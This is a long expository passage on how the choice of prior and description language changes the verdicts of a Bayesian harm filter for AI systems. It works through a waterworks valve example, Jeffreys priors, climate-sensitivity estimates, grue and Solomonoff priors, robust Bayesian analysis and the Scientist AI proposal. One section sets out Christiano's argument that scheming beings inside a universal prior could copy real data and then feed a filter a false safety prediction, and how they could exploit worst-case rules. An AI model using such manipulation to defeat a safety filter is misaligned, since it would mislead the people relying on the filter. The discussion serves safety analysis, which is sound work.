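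Newer work varies the percentile over time. In *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs*, Song, Wang and Zhou (2026) have an agent judge its options by a low percentile of future reward while data are scarce, and by higher percentiles as data accumulate. The percentile's effect on the agent's valuations shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the amount of data. The agent raises the percentile most for actions it has seldom tried, so that it will try them more. That would be a poor policy for a harm filter, and the paper distinguishes its aim from safe exploration, which deals with actions that are dangerous in themselves.

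A percentile gives a weaker guarantee than the relative cut-off. Song and colleagues note, in their own setting, that the probability attached to a percentile holds when we treat the true model as a random draw from the posterior. For a harm filter, an allowed action then has a risk above C with probability at most gamma, if the prior was right. The relative cut-off's guarantee holds whichever theory on the list is true, and it covers all actions and times at once. If the true theory has a weight of 0.03 and is the only one that predicts a burst, a total-mass rule with gamma at 0.05 will allow the action.

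A smaller gamma can restore the stronger guarantee. The supermartingale argument also applies to the combined weight of a true theory and its exact copies. With probability at least 1 − delta, that combined weight stays at or above delta times its prior value. If the combined prior weight is 0.12 and delta is 0.05, any gamma below 0.006 is small enough, and splitting the hazard does not require a smaller one.

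But with a gamma that small, negligible theories can together block an action. A thousand absurd theories, each with a weight of 0.00001, have a total weight of 0.01, which is enough. A relative cut-off with alpha just below 0.006 would ignore them all if a few theories held most of the weight.

### Equal weight on which scale?

Some unknowns are continuous, such as the rate at which fast closures burst the main. Each rate from 0 to 1 is then a separate theory, and a smooth prior gives each one zero weight. So a cut-off rule can work only after someone divides the range into cells, which is another way of splitting theories.

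Suppose the engineers start with equal weight on all burst rates, then make 1,000 trial closures without a burst. With alpha at 0.1 and cells 0.001 wide, the plausible set extends up to a rate of 0.002. With cells 0.00001 wide, it stops at 0.00009. If C is 0.0007, the rule blocks the next closure with the coarse cells and allows it with the fine cells, although the posterior is the same.

Averaging does not require dividing theories into cells, but it still requires a prior, and a prior that gives "equal weight everywhere" depends on the scale used. A prior that is uniform in the rate puts 99.9 per cent of its weight on rates above one in a thousand. A prior that is uniform in the logarithm of the rate, from one in a million up to 1, puts only half its weight on those rates.

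The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a recipe that gives the same answer on every scale. It makes the prior proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the probabilities of the data respond to a small change in the unknown quantity. For a rate r in a fixed number of trials, the result is

prior density ∝ 1 / √(r × (1 − r))

Stretching part of the scale lowers the Fisher information there by just enough to keep the total weight on that part the same. After n trials without harm, the average harm rate is 1/(n + 2) under the uniform prior and 0.5/(n + 1) under the Jeffreys prior.

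| Prior | Estimate after 1,000 harm-free trials | Verdict with C = 0.0007 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform in the rate | 0.0010 | Block |
| Jeffreys | 0.0005 | Allow |
| Uniform in the logarithm, from 10^−6 to 1 | 0.00016 | Allow |

More harm-free trials lower all these estimates, but the uniform prior's estimate stays about twice the Jeffreys prior's. The averaging rule would first allow a closure after 714 harm-free trials with the Jeffreys prior and after 1,427 with the uniform prior. A single burst in 1,000 trials would narrow the ratio to about 1.3, with estimates of 0.0015 for the Jeffreys prior and 0.0020 for the uniform prior. The choice of scale therefore matters most for harms that have never happened.

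The total-mass rule also depends on the scale. After 1,000 harm-free trials, about 50 per cent of the posterior lies above 0.0007 with the uniform prior and about 24 per cent with the Jeffreys prior. With gamma at 0.05, the filter would allow a closure after roughly 4,280 such trials with the uniform prior and 2,740 with the Jeffreys prior.

The Jeffreys prior removes the choice of scale, but it depends on the design of the experiment. If the engineers had planned to continue until the first burst, the Jeffreys prior would be proportional to 1 / (r × √(1 − r)). That prior has infinite weight near zero, and no number of harm-free trials makes it finite.

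A more serious objection to using the Jeffreys prior in a harm filter comes from climate science. In *Bayesian deconstruction of climate sensitivity estimates using simple models*, Annan and Hargreaves (2020) point out that this prior gives zero probability to possibilities about which the observations are uninformative, which they call a "see no evil" approach. The filter would give zero probability to a hazard that no sensor could detect, and updating could never raise it.

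### The case of climate sensitivity

Climate scientists have argued over the choice of scale for two decades. Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming after a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. The feedback parameter is the extra heat that the planet sends into space for each degree of warming, in watts per square metre. One determines the other:

sensitivity in °C ≈ 3.7 / feedback

A planet that sheds heat easily has high feedback and low sensitivity. A prior that is uniform in one quantity is far from uniform in the other. If each can range from 0.37 to 10, a prior uniform in sensitivity gives a 42 per cent chance that sensitivity is above 6 °C, while a prior uniform in feedback gives a 2.6 per cent chance.

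Frame, Booth and colleagues (2005), in *Constraining climate forecasts*, drew attention to how much the choice of prior matters. They proposed making the prior uniform in whichever quantity the researcher wants to estimate. In a blog post, *comment on frame et al* (2006), James Annan agreed about the problem but objected that this solution contradicts itself. Suppose a measurement of some positive quantity X gives 2, with a standard error of 0.5. A researcher estimating X finds a 2.3 per cent chance that X is above 3, while one estimating X⁴ finds a 7.8 per cent chance that X⁴ is above 81. Since 81 is 3⁴, these are the same claim and cannot have different probabilities.

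Annan and Hargreaves later measured the effect on real data. They updated three priors with each of three kinds of evidence and reported the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of sensitivity, in °C:

| Evidence | Uniform in sensitivity | Uniform in feedback | Half-Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last ice age | 1.0–4.2 | 0.5–3.0 | 1.0–3.8 |
| Warming since the 19th century | 1.2–6.3 | 1.0–3.1 | 1.1–5.0 |
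| Year-to-year variation | 1.2–6.9 | 1.1–3.2 | 1.2–5.2 |

The half-Cauchy prior has a long tail in both quantities. Annan and Hargreaves find it attractive but do not claim that everyone should use it.

The lower ends are close together for the last two kinds of evidence, but the upper ends differ by a factor of about two. Suppose a planner accepts a coastal scheme that would fail at a sensitivity above 4 °C only if the chance of a sensitivity that high is below 5 per cent. Using the record of warming since the 19th century, the planner would reject the scheme under a prior uniform in sensitivity but accept it under a prior uniform in feedback.

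The estimates also depend on the uniform prior's upper limit of 10 °C. The evidence does not completely exclude a feedback of zero, at which sensitivity would be infinite. Annan and Hargreaves warn that raising the limit would therefore raise the estimates without bound.

More evidence has reduced the disagreement. A large community assessment in 2020 combined the historical and ancient records with studies of the physical processes behind each feedback. Its central 66 per cent range was 2.6 to 3.9 °C with a prior uniform in feedback and 2.8 to 4.5 °C with a prior uniform in sensitivity. Without the process studies, the 95th percentile was 5.2 °C with the feedback prior and 6.9 °C with the sensitivity prior.

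To make the prior uniform in sensitivity, the assessment had to assume that the separate feedbacks tend to cancel one another, with a correlation of about −0.83 between any one feedback and the sum of the rest. No evidence suggested so strong a correlation. A prior that seemed neutral about sensitivity therefore implied a definite claim about the feedbacks.

Marvel and Webb (2025) draw on their own work on that assessment in *Towards robust community assessments of the Earth's climate sensitivity*. They count the prior among the "unavoidable subjective decisions", along with the choice of evidence and of the model that interprets it. Using evidence from the last ice age, they show that even an unstable climate looks plausible if the prior gives equal weight to every strength of dependence between feedback and background temperature. A prior based on published physics largely removes that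 possibility.

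## Whether any language or simplicity measure is the right one

Climate scientists could use published physics to choose a prior, but a filter that has to judge any action needs a more general basis. Many people hope that one measure of simplicity is better than the others for everyone. Their case depends on four claims, each of which faces a serious objection. First, some generalisations are simpler than others, whatever language people use. Second, where the choice of language makes a difference, data should soon remove it. Third, if some of the difference remains, mathematicians should be able to tell natural languages from contrived ones. Fourth, computers should be able to approximate the resulting prior well enough to use it.

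### Green, grue and the choice of basic words

The philosopher Nelson Goodman attacked the first claim in 1955 with an invented colour word. An object is grue if it is green and someone has observed it, or if it is blue and nobody has yet. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" predicts that the next one will be green, but "all emeralds are grue" predicts blue.

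Green seems simpler to us than grue because the definition of grue mentions observation. Someone who grew up with the words grue and bleen, where bleen means blue if observed and green if not, would define green as "grue if observed and bleen if not". That person would find green the more complicated word.

Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that which programs count as simple depends on the machine that runs them. The Solomonoff prior covers every program that a chosen universal machine can run and gives shorter programs more weight, so choosing the machine amounts to choosing the description language. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones forever. On what Neth calls a "gruesome" machine, which has different basic operations, the second program is shorter. After ten zeros, the prior based on Python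 therefore gives a higher probability to another zero, while the prior based on the gruesome machine gives a higher probability to a one.

We can call a valve movement at the waterworks "slafe" if it is either slow and harmless or fast and harmful. Every movement so far has been slow and harmless, so every one has been both safe and slafe. "All movements are safe" predicts that a fast closure will do no harm, and "all movements are slafe" predicts that it will. "Slafe" is the better guide here because a fast closure can cause water hammer, a damaging pressure surge. Most people are sure which word is the odd one in the emerald example, but for an untried action the odd word may describe the real danger.

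Goodman himself answered that people rightly generalise with words such as "green" because they have long used those words to make predictions. By that standard, "water hammer" is a good basic term for hydraulic engineers, who have used it for generations, but an unfamiliar one for everyone else.

Even a natural machine leaves some weight on grue-like switches. Rathmanner and Hutter show that after n ones in a row, the Solomonoff prior assigns a probability of roughly 2^(−K(n)) to a zero coming next, where K(n) is the length of the shortest program that prints n. A break is therefore more probable after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093, because a million has a shorter description. They defend this as reasonable caution about simple numbers, and point out that the probability is tiny in either case. But which numbers count as simple also depends on the machine. With a machine that works in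 powers of two, the prior could instead give more weight to a break after 1,048,576 ones.

### What more data can settle

Rathmanner and Hutter accept that for any short record, somebody could build a machine that predicts whatever continuation they choose. They reply that the machine's influence fades as the record grows, so the choice of machine matters only for short records. They suggest lengthening the record by placing background knowledge before the data, or giving that knowledge to the machine as an extra input when measuring each theory's length. The extra input cannot make a theory longer, because a program can ignore it.

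This is a good defence of forecasting, where each new observation tests the next prediction, but a long record may contain little evidence about an untried action. Suppose the engineers load ten million pages of hydraulics, including reports of fast closures that burst mains elsewhere. Theory T, which predicts water hammer, can now be described in a few bits by referring to those reports, while a description of theory S must include why this main is an exception. The library may well turn odds that favoured S into odds that favour T. But if the exception takes 5 bits to state in one language and 12 in another, the odds in the two languages still differ by a factor of 128, and another ten million pages will not change that unless they contain information about this main.

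A record of any length can also count as short on some machine. Leike and Hutter prove this for an agent that cares only about its first m steps. In the simplest case, where each action is 0 or 1, they take an ordinary machine and require every program to begin with m extra bits, one for each step. If a step's bit is 1, the machine flips the agent's action at that step before the program sees it. Every string of m extra bits has the same weight, so the program is equally likely to receive any sequence of m actions, whatever the agent does. The probability that the prior gives to any run of observations therefore doesn't depend on the agent's actions.

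If m is a million and a harm filter averages over this prior, its estimates for the next closure and the next opening will be equal, because nothing in the first million steps can link the harm to the action. This would hold even after a thousand closures that each burst a main and a thousand openings that did no harm.

Leike and Hutter call this machine unnatural because it has no program of m bits or fewer. The description is fair, but the argument from long records then works only after someone has excluded the unnatural machines.

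### The search for a natural machine

In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010), Müller looked for an objective way to exclude contrived computers, based on the idea that they should be hard for other computers to imitate. A computer with a million random bits built in can imitate an ordinary one with one extra bit, but the ordinary one needs all million bits to imitate it.

Müller defined a random walk from one universal computer to another. After a computer reads one bit of input, it treats the rest of the input as some other computer would, and the walk moves to that other computer. The walk follows each possible bit with probability one half if both lead to universal computers, and otherwise follows the one that does. Müller hoped that in the long run the walk would spend a fixed share of its time at each computer, called a stationary distribution, with very little at the contrived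 ones. Averaging the priors of all the computers, weighted by these shares, would give a prior that did not depend on any one computer.

No such shares exist, because a walk that can wander off forever does not settle into fixed shares. Müller constructs an endless chain of universal computers in which each leads to the next with a probability that quickly approaches 1. For example, if the walk leaves the chain with probability 1/4 at the first computer, 1/8 at the second, 1/16 at the third and so on, it has about a 58 per cent chance of never leaving. Müller compares the chain to a computer virus, because each computer in it imitates many slightly altered copies of itself.

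Some smaller sets of computers do have stationary distributions, but someone has to choose the set. Müller also gives a more general reason for the failure. If a computer's outputs are relabelled, so that it prints one string wherever it used to print another, the new computer has exactly the same pattern of imitation as the original, so no test based on imitation can rank one above the other. There are infinitely many relabellings, and they cannot all have the same positive probability, because the probabilities must sum to 1. Müller argues that this ambiguity would defeat any other attempt to remove the dependence on the choice of computer, because relabelling the strings just renames the things they describe (grue is one such renaming).

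*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls Müller's attempt "remarkable but unsuccessful" and suggests that any definition of a natural machine should at least exclude the known bad ones, such as the machine that scrambles actions and the machine behind the dogmatic prior. This would rule out some disastrous machines but still allow many others.

People can still appeal to facts outside mathematics to choose a language. Rathmanner and Hutter suggest using the assembly language of ordinary processors, the basic instructions that a chip carries out. If someone hides a long string behind a short word in a new programming language, the full string reappears when a compiler translates the program into assembly. Like the test for a short interpreter, this check would still miss a bias of a few bits.

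*Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) proposes using the universe itself as the reference machine. The complexity of a message would then be the volume of the smallest physical machine that can compute it. Physics would determine the language, but nobody could calculate these volumes without already knowing a good deal of physics, and the theories being compared disagree about some of it.

The same paper reports that Ray Solomonoff did find an objective machine but rejected it because it contained no prior information. He thought a subjective choice of machine was desirable. On this view, the engineers should use the language with a word for water hammer because they know about it. That is sensible for a waterworks, but it also makes the description language a form of expert opinion, which other experts can dispute and which can leave out a hazard that none of them has met.

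### Convergence or a prior that a computer can use

Even if there is no single natural machine, long records can bring the predictions of different priors together. The invariance theorem limits how far apart two Solomonoff priors can be, so neither gives zero probability to anything to which the other gives positive probability. Their predictions therefore almost surely converge as data accumulate, by a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962. "Almost surely" means that any exceptions lie in a set of sequences to which the priors give zero probability.

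No computer can calculate a Solomonoff prior, because no general method finds the shortest program for a string. Defenders reply that computers can approximate it, for example by stopping the search for short programs after a fixed time. Neth argues that this reply conflicts with another defence, that Solomonoff priors based on different languages eventually converge, because computable approximations need not converge.

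The argument uses a construction that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. It starts with any prior that a computer can calculate and builds a sequence of zeros and ones by always choosing the digit to which the prior gives the lower probability, so the prior never gives the next digit a probability above one half. If the prior gave the whole sequence a positive probability, the probabilities it gave to successive digits would eventually rise above one half, so it must give the sequence probability zero. Yet a computer can produce the sequence, because it can calculate the prior's probabilities at each step. Every computable prior therefore rules out some computable pattern, and two priors may rule out different ones.

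Suppose one prior models the waterworks' daily check as a fair coin flip, so an endless run of normal readings has zero probability. Another prior puts half its weight on that endless run and half on the coin. After ten normal readings, the second prior gives the endless run a probability of 99.9 per cent, while the first still gives it zero. The probability that tomorrow's reading will be normal is then nearly one under the second prior and one half under the first, and more normal readings widen the gap. Neth cites a general result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart (2018): if one prior gives some probability to something that another rules out, the first must also give some probability to the same evidence driving the two towards complete disagreement.

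The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg also examined Putnam's construction and concluded in 2019 that "Putnam's argument stands". Neth reports that Sterkenburg found that even approximating Solomonoff's predictions is harder than defenders of the theory suggest. An algorithm can approach the correct prediction in the limit without getting closer at every step, so nobody can tell from its current output how far off it is.

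A defender of the Solomonoff prior might say that a system's real probabilities are the ideal ones and that the system uses the approximation only to report them. Neth doubts that any physical system could hold a prior that no computer can calculate. Another response is to accept only approximations that agree about what is impossible. Their predictions would then converge, but they would all have to rule out some computable patterns in advance, which the Solomonoff prior was meant to avoid.

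That drawback seems acceptable for a harm filter, because a working filter can use only a limited list of theories in any case, and the safety guarantees already require the true theory to be on the list. If two filters use the same list and give every theory on it some weight, neither assigns zero probability to anything the other considers possible. Their predictions about what they observe will then converge even if their description languages differ. If the lists differ, the predictions may never converge. Whether or not the lists match, the filters may still disagree about what would happen after a fast closure that nobody tries.

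### What each measure makes plausible

Program length is also only one way to measure simplicity. Its rivals favour different theories and neglect different dangers.

| Measure | Favours theories that | Tends to neglect |
|---|---|---|
| Program length | Are short to state | Hazards that take many bits to describe |
| Length plus a time penalty | Are short and quick to run | Exact but slow simulations |
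| Trees of recent readings | Depend only on the last few readings | Delayed effects |
| Grammar over chosen operations | Need few of those operations | Rules that need other operations |
| Bias of a trained network | Many settings of the network can express | Theories that need finely tuned settings |

Leonid Levin's measure, as Rathmanner and Hutter explain, adds the logarithm of the number of steps a program runs for to the program's length. This makes the measure computable, because a program that runs too long eventually drops out of the search. Suppose a detailed simulation of water in the main takes 200 bits to state and 2^60 steps to run, while an engineer's rule of thumb takes 230 bits and 2^20 steps. Length alone favors the simulation by 30 bits, or about a billion to one. With the time penalty, the totals are 260 for the simulation and 250 for the rule of thumb, which favors the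 rule of thumb by about a thousand to one. If the simulation is the only one of the two that captures the surge that bursts the main, the time penalty has made the filter less safe.

Context tree weighting restricts the theories to trees that predict the next bit of data from at most the last d bits. Each tree's prior weight is 2 to the power of minus its code length. There are 458,330 such trees when d is 5, and the number roughly squares each time d increases by 1. A program can still calculate the exact average over all of them using a single data structure. But if an effect comes six bits after its cause, no tree of depth five can represent the connection.

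Rough measures can still find real structure. Ordinary file compressors give a crude estimate of program length, and Rathmanner and Hutter report that a similarity measure based on such estimates correctly reconstructed the evolutionary tree of 24 mammals from their DNA. The researchers did not have to settle which machine was natural first. But this approach needs structure in the data, and a hazard that nobody has triggered leaves no pattern to compress.

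A grammar builds theories from a fixed stock of words and operations. Suppose a main has shaken dangerously every day so far, with exactly one of two pumps running each day. Under one rule, the main shakes if pump 1 or pump 2 is running. Under another, it shakes unless both are running. The engineers now want to run both pumps for the first time.

Grammar A has the operations "and", "or" and "not", plus a word for each of the two pumps. At each step, each of these five items has probability 1/5. The first rule takes three steps, so its probability is 1/125. The second takes four steps ("not", "and" and the two pumps), so its probability is 1/625. These probabilities give odds of 5 to 1 that running both pumps will shake the main.

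Grammar B has only one operation, "not both", which is enough to build all the others. Each step is a choice among three items. The second rule now takes three choices, so its probability is 1/27. The first becomes "not both (not both 1 and 1) and (not both 2 and 2)", which takes seven choices and has a probability of 1/2,187. The odds are now 81 to 1 against shaking. A filter that averages over the two rules gives a probability of harm of 0.83 with grammar A and 0.012 with grammar B.

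Psychologists have found a way to test which grammar people use. In *The Logical Primitives of Thought* (2016), Steven Piantadosi, Joshua Tenenbaum and Noah Goodman ran large experiments in which people learned rules from examples. If people use a particular grammar, rules that are long in that grammar should take them longer to learn, so different sets of basic operations predict different learning curves. People's answers fitted a rich set of logical operations better than a minimal one like grammar B. The set that fitted best also included statements about "all" or "some" objects, but not statements about all or some properties of objects.

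This evidence could help a designer choose a description language whose priors match people's expectations. But it only shows which rules people find easy to learn, and events such as burst pipes may not follow those rules.

Neural networks, which learn by adjusting millions or billions of numerical weights, favour some solutions over others even though no one specifies this preference explicitly. Random starting points and training tend to favour ways of fitting the data that work for a wide range of weights over those that need precise weights. In the statistician Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory, the learning coefficient measures this range. A smaller coefficient means that a larger region of weights fits almost as well. If two regions fit equally well and have coefficients of 10 and 12, the posterior odds in favour of the first grow roughly as the square of the number of data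 points. With 10,000 data points, that is a factor of about 100 million.

A network behaves quite differently here from two written theories, which keep their prior odds forever if they fit the data equally well. *Simple versus Short* (2024), by the mathematician Daniel Murfet, argues that the kind of simplicity favoured in training a network is not the same as a short description. In one setting, it also favours solutions that correct their own errors while running, which can make them longer. Training a network to approximate a program-length prior may therefore add a second preference to the one for short programs.

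### Theories that contain schemers

A prior over all programs includes programs that nobody would think of as theories of a water system. In *What Does the Universal Prior Actually Look Like?* (2016), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that some of these programs could have a large share of the prior's weight.

A short program can simulate a whole universe from simple laws of physics. Intelligent beings might evolve there and work out that someone elsewhere makes important decisions with a program-length prior. They could then write a copy of that person's data in an easily located part of their universe. A program that runs those laws and reads that location would then be a theory that fits the data. The beings could supply correct readings for years and then a false prediction when it mattered.

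How much this matters depends on the difference in bits. Suppose the true theory takes 500 bits, including those needed to point to this particular water system, and the beings' program takes 480. The odds are then about a million to one in favour of the beings' program, and stay there as long as the beings copy the readings correctly.

The most direct reply is that the beings' program may not be shorter, because it also has to identify the same water system among everything else they might copy. Christiano answers that the beings could concentrate on the data behind important decisions, which narrows the choice, while the true theory needs the full number of bits to locate its data. Nobody has been able to count these bits. A penalty on running time would also count against a program that simulates a universe, but it would count against the true theory too if that theory runs our universe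 from the beginning.

In the 2026 Scientist AI paper, Bengio and colleagues reply that a posterior can contain models of malicious agents without being a malicious agent itself, because Bayes' rule gives it no goal. If such a model came to dominate the posterior, they expect that people could discover it by asking the system how it explains its data. They add that this would make the filter more cautious, since a model that includes a malicious agent would predict the harm the agent does.

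This last point is convincing when the agent, such as a saboteur at the waterworks, is part of the world the theory describes. It is weaker against Christiano's beings, who write the theory's predictions themselves and could predict that a fast closure will do no harm.

The beings' influence also depends on the decision rule. If the rule averages across theories, a heavily weighted theory that falsely predicts safety lowers the estimate of harm. A worst-case rule with a relative cut-off instead uses the highest estimate among the plausible theories. One low estimate cannot lower that maximum, so the beings would succeed only if they pushed the true theory out of the plausible set. A small enough alpha would make this unlikely, but the beings could still exploit the worst-case rule to block every action by predicting harm from all of them.

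### The prior in the Scientist AI proposal

The 2026 proposal by Bengio and colleagues starts from true-or-false statements in natural language, mathematics or code, such as "the main burst on Tuesday", and does not choose a machine. They define the prior over every consistent way of assigning true or false to all these statements, together with the causal models that connect them. A causal model is a program that specifies how each statement's truth depends on other statements and on chance.

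The prior must be broad and neutral, give every causal model some weight, and treat the chance events as independent of one another. Many priors meet these conditions, including those of both languages at the waterworks, so the proposal leaves the choice between them open.

Some features of the design help with problems that other simplicity priors face. Two causal models can both be true, for instance when they are different programs for the same calculation. Equivalent versions of a hazard therefore need not compete for weight the way they do when a filter treats them as rival theories. The system still has to learn which programs are equivalent.

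The paper also requires every future event to follow a mechanism that already governs some past event. This excludes a law that changes on a certain date, the crudest kind of grue. It does not help decide between S and T, because under T the same law of water hammer has always applied to every closure, and slow closures never caused water hammer.

Bengio and colleagues offer a further defence that bears on grue. If the system gave "harm" a hidden, twisted meaning, that meaning would have to fit paraphrases, translations, measurements and contradictions across many sources, and they argue that this would usually require a longer description. This is a good reason to prefer a prior built on a large body of language to one built on a few sensor codes. They treat this claim about length as an assumption for experiments to test. The defence is weakest where meanings differ only about events that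 no source has described.

The safety theorem deals with the separate danger that training might produce a predictor whose errors combine to allow a disaster. Possible predictors are grouped by how far their answers are, overall, from the posterior. The chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group at the start of training, multiplied by the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If the share is at most one in a million and training raises it at most a hundredfold, the chance is at most one in 10,000.

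The theorem uses the posterior itself to decide which predictors are dangerous. If leaving the valve alone carries a 0.005 chance of a burst under both theories, then in language 1, where the average probability of a burst after a fast closure is 0.045, the closure raises the odds by a factor of about 9.4. In language 2, which has no word for water hammer, the average is 0.007 and the factor is about 1.4. A filter that blocks any action that at least doubles the odds would block the closure in language 1 but allow it in language 2, even though the closure has a 0.4 chance of bursting the main if T is true. A predictor that matched the language 2 posterior perfectly would still count as safe, provided the limit for the whole deployment was also a doubling of the odds.

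Bengio and colleagues also require that a filter using the exact posterior keep the total risk, measured under that posterior, below the limit. Designers have to check or assume that this holds for each kind of harm.

The paper's definition of a predictor with no stake in the outcome also depends on the prior. Such a predictor must give matching answers when someone swaps future outcomes in a way that leaves the prior unchanged. In one example, a marker moves left or right at random, and the predictor's announced probability can influence each move. If the prior treats left and right alike, this test excludes a predictor that steers the marker towards a fixed point on the right. A less even prior permits fewer swaps, so the test excludes less. The paper accepts that the test provides neutrality "only up to the evenness of the prior".

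Someone might also design the prior, or select the data, so that an accurate posterior leads the system towards harm. The paper leaves this case out of scope and assumes that the prior and the data serve only to describe the world. Omitting water hammer from the language would affect the valve in the same way whether the omission was accidental or deliberate, and the theorem would hold in either case.

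## Robust Bayesian analysis: checking a class of priors

The engineers can find out whether the choice of language matters without first agreeing on one. They can collect every prior they would defend, run the filter with each, and shut the valve quickly only if doing so passes the filter under every prior. Statisticians call this robust Bayesian analysis. James Berger, who did much to develop it in the 1980s, held that an answer is good only if every reasonable prior and model would give roughly the same one (reported in Lavine 1987, *Prior Influence in Bayesian Statistics*). His reason was that priors "can never be quantified or elicited exactly" (quoted in Watson and Holmes 2014, *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*).

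Robust Bayesian analysis replaces the single prior with a class of priors and computes the lowest and highest estimates of harm that any of them gives after updating on the data. If the whole range lies below the harm threshold C, the action can go ahead. If the range includes C, the decision depends on the prior, and a cautious filter would block the action or refer it to a person.

The class of priors must be large enough to reflect real doubt, but also easy to explain and compute with. Pericchi (1998), in *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness*, takes these criteria from Berger and warns that the class of all priors usually gives posterior probabilities anywhere from 0 to 1. A filter that used this class would block every action that had a high probability of harm under at least one theory.

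### Contaminating the prior

One popular class comes from Peter Huber's work on robust statistics. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, start with a base prior and suppose that a share epsilon of it may be wrong:

prior = (1 − epsilon) × base prior + epsilon × q

Here q is the contamination, another prior that replaces the faulty share. If q can be any prior at all, T gets its highest posterior weight when q puts everything on T. Write b_S and b_T for the base weights of S and T, and f_S and f_T for the probabilities they gave to the data. Bayes' rule then gives

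upper P(T | D) = [(1 − epsilon) × b_T + epsilon] × f_T / {[(1 − epsilon) × b_T + epsilon] × f_T + (1 − epsilon) × b_S × f_S}

In language 2, which has no word for water hammer, T has a weight of 1/65. S and T fit the records equally well, so the likelihoods cancel and the formula becomes

upper P(T | D) = (1 − epsilon) / 65 + epsilon

With epsilon at 0.05, T's weight is at most 0.065. A relative cut-off with alpha at 0.1 still excludes T, so the rule allows the fast closure under every prior in the class. With epsilon at 0.1, T's weight can reach 0.114, which is enough to put T in the plausible set and block the fast closure. The decision changes at an epsilon of about 0.086.

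Arbitrary contamination can put weight on any theory, however long or strange. If the list also includes a variant of S in which the next untried action is certain to do harm, q can put all its weight on that variant. The variant fits the records as well as S does, so an epsilon of 0.1 gets it past the cut-off too, and the filter blocks every new action. Berger and Berliner also study narrower classes, in which the contamination or the resulting prior must have a single peak. That restriction makes sense for a burst rate, which lies on a scale from 0 to 1, but theories written as programs have no natural order, so a prior over them has no peaks in this sense.

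### Languages within c bits

DeRobertis and Hartigan (1981), in *Bayesian Inference Using Intervals of Measures*, instead put a lower and an upper bound on the weight of each theory. The weights need not add up to 1, because Bayes' rule rescales them. Pericchi notes that this class is convenient to compute with but that the bounds can be very hard to choose.

Description languages supply natural bounds, because a language within c bits of the original changes each weight w by at most a factor of 2^c:

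2^(−c) × w ≤ new weight ≤ 2^c × w

Every such language therefore produces a prior in this class. The worst prior for the fast closure multiplies T's weight by 2^c and divides S's by the same amount, so the odds against T fall by a factor of 4^c. When c = 1, the odds fall from 64:1 to 16:1, which gives T a weight of 1/17 (0.059), and the cut-off still excludes it. When c = 2, the odds fall to 4:1, which gives T a weight of 0.2, and the filter blocks the action.

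The result depends on rescaling the weights last. Lavine studies a related class whose weights must already add up to 1. If each weight in that class may be up to four times its original value, T's weight is at most 4/65, or 0.062, and the fast closure seems safe. But the fast closure no longer seems safe under a language that lengthens S from 10 bits to 12 and shortens T from 16 to 14, even though this changes no length by more than two bits.

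The class also contains priors that no language could produce, since a language cannot shorten every theory at once. A verdict that holds across the class therefore holds in every language within c bits, but one that fails may fail only under a prior that matches no actual language. A theory missing from the starting prior has zero probability throughout the class, because 2^c times zero is zero. Contamination can give such a theory positive probability, but only if somebody has thought of it.

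*Robustness Analysis of Bayesian Networks with Local Convex Sets of Distributions* (2013) describes such bounds as intervals of odds. For S and T with c at 1, the interval runs from 16:1 to 256:1. It stays the same width until the two theories predict an observation differently, and then it narrows. DeRobertis and Hartigan show that the range of an estimate eventually shrinks in proportion to its posterior standard deviation.

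Lavine's calculations illustrate this for an event that has not happened yet. The base prior is uniform in the event's rate, and the alternatives may weight each rate at between half and double its base weight. Before any trials, the event's probability is 0.50 under the base prior and at most 0.67 in the class. After ten trials without the event, these estimates fall to about 0.09 and 0.13. The gap has shrunk from 0.17 to 0.05, but the highest estimate is still about one and a half times the base estimate, so the choice of prior still matters if C lies between them.

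The prior that puts the most weight on high rates of harm is not always the worst one. In another of Lavine's examples, the prior gives weight 0.8 to a rate of 0.1, and weight 0.1 each to rates of 0.8 and 0.9. After one trial without the event, its probability on the next trial is 0.129. Shifting the weight from the rate of 0.8 to the rate of 0.9 lowers that probability to 0.122, because a trial without the event is stronger evidence against the higher rate. A program that searches for the worst prior therefore has to account for both how well each theory fits the data and how much harm it predicts.

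### The smallest c that reverses a verdict

If the engineers don't know which value of c to check, they can report the smallest c at which some prior in the class reverses the verdict.

For the averaging rule, this takes one line of arithmetic. Lavine pictures the calculation as a seesaw. Here the balance point is C, and each theory sits at its own probability of harm, h, and presses down with its posterior weight, w. The average exceeds C when the theories above C outweigh those below it, with each weight multiplied by its distance from C. The worst prior multiplies the weights above C by 2^c and divides those below by 2^c, so an allowed action becomes a blocked one at

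smallest c = ½ × log₂ [ Σ w × (C − h) over theories with h < C / Σ w × (h − C) over theories with h > C ]

For an action that the filter blocks, the fraction is inverted. With C at 0.05, S contributes 64 × 0.049 and T contributes 1 × 0.35 (the common factor of 1/65 cancels), so the ratio is 8.96 and the smallest c is 1.58 bits.

Under the relative cut-off, T enters the set when the odds against it fall to 9 to 1, so the smallest c is ½ × log₂(64/9), or 1.42 bits. The other rules work out similarly:

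| Rule | Verdict in language 2 | Smallest c that reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | Allow | 1.58 |
| Relative cut-off, alpha = 0.1 | Allow | 1.42 |
| Coverage, beta = 0.9 | Allow | 1.42 |
| Largest product | Block | 1.32 |

If lengths are whole numbers of bits, two bits are enough to reverse any of them.

The smallest c can show that a decision is sensitive to the prior even when the estimated harm is well below the threshold. In the earlier example with four theories of the pipes, the relative cut-off with an alpha of 0.2 gave an estimated risk of 0.02, a fifth of the threshold. But the smallest c is only 0.21 bits, which is enough to bring in theory 3.

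A verdict that holds when description lengths shift by up to 30 bits will still hold if the language lacks a word or two, but some changes of programming language could overturn it, since an interpreter can take hundreds of bits. The builders could write the leading theories in several languages they consider sensible, measure how much the lengths differ, and compare that difference with the smallest c that changes the verdict.

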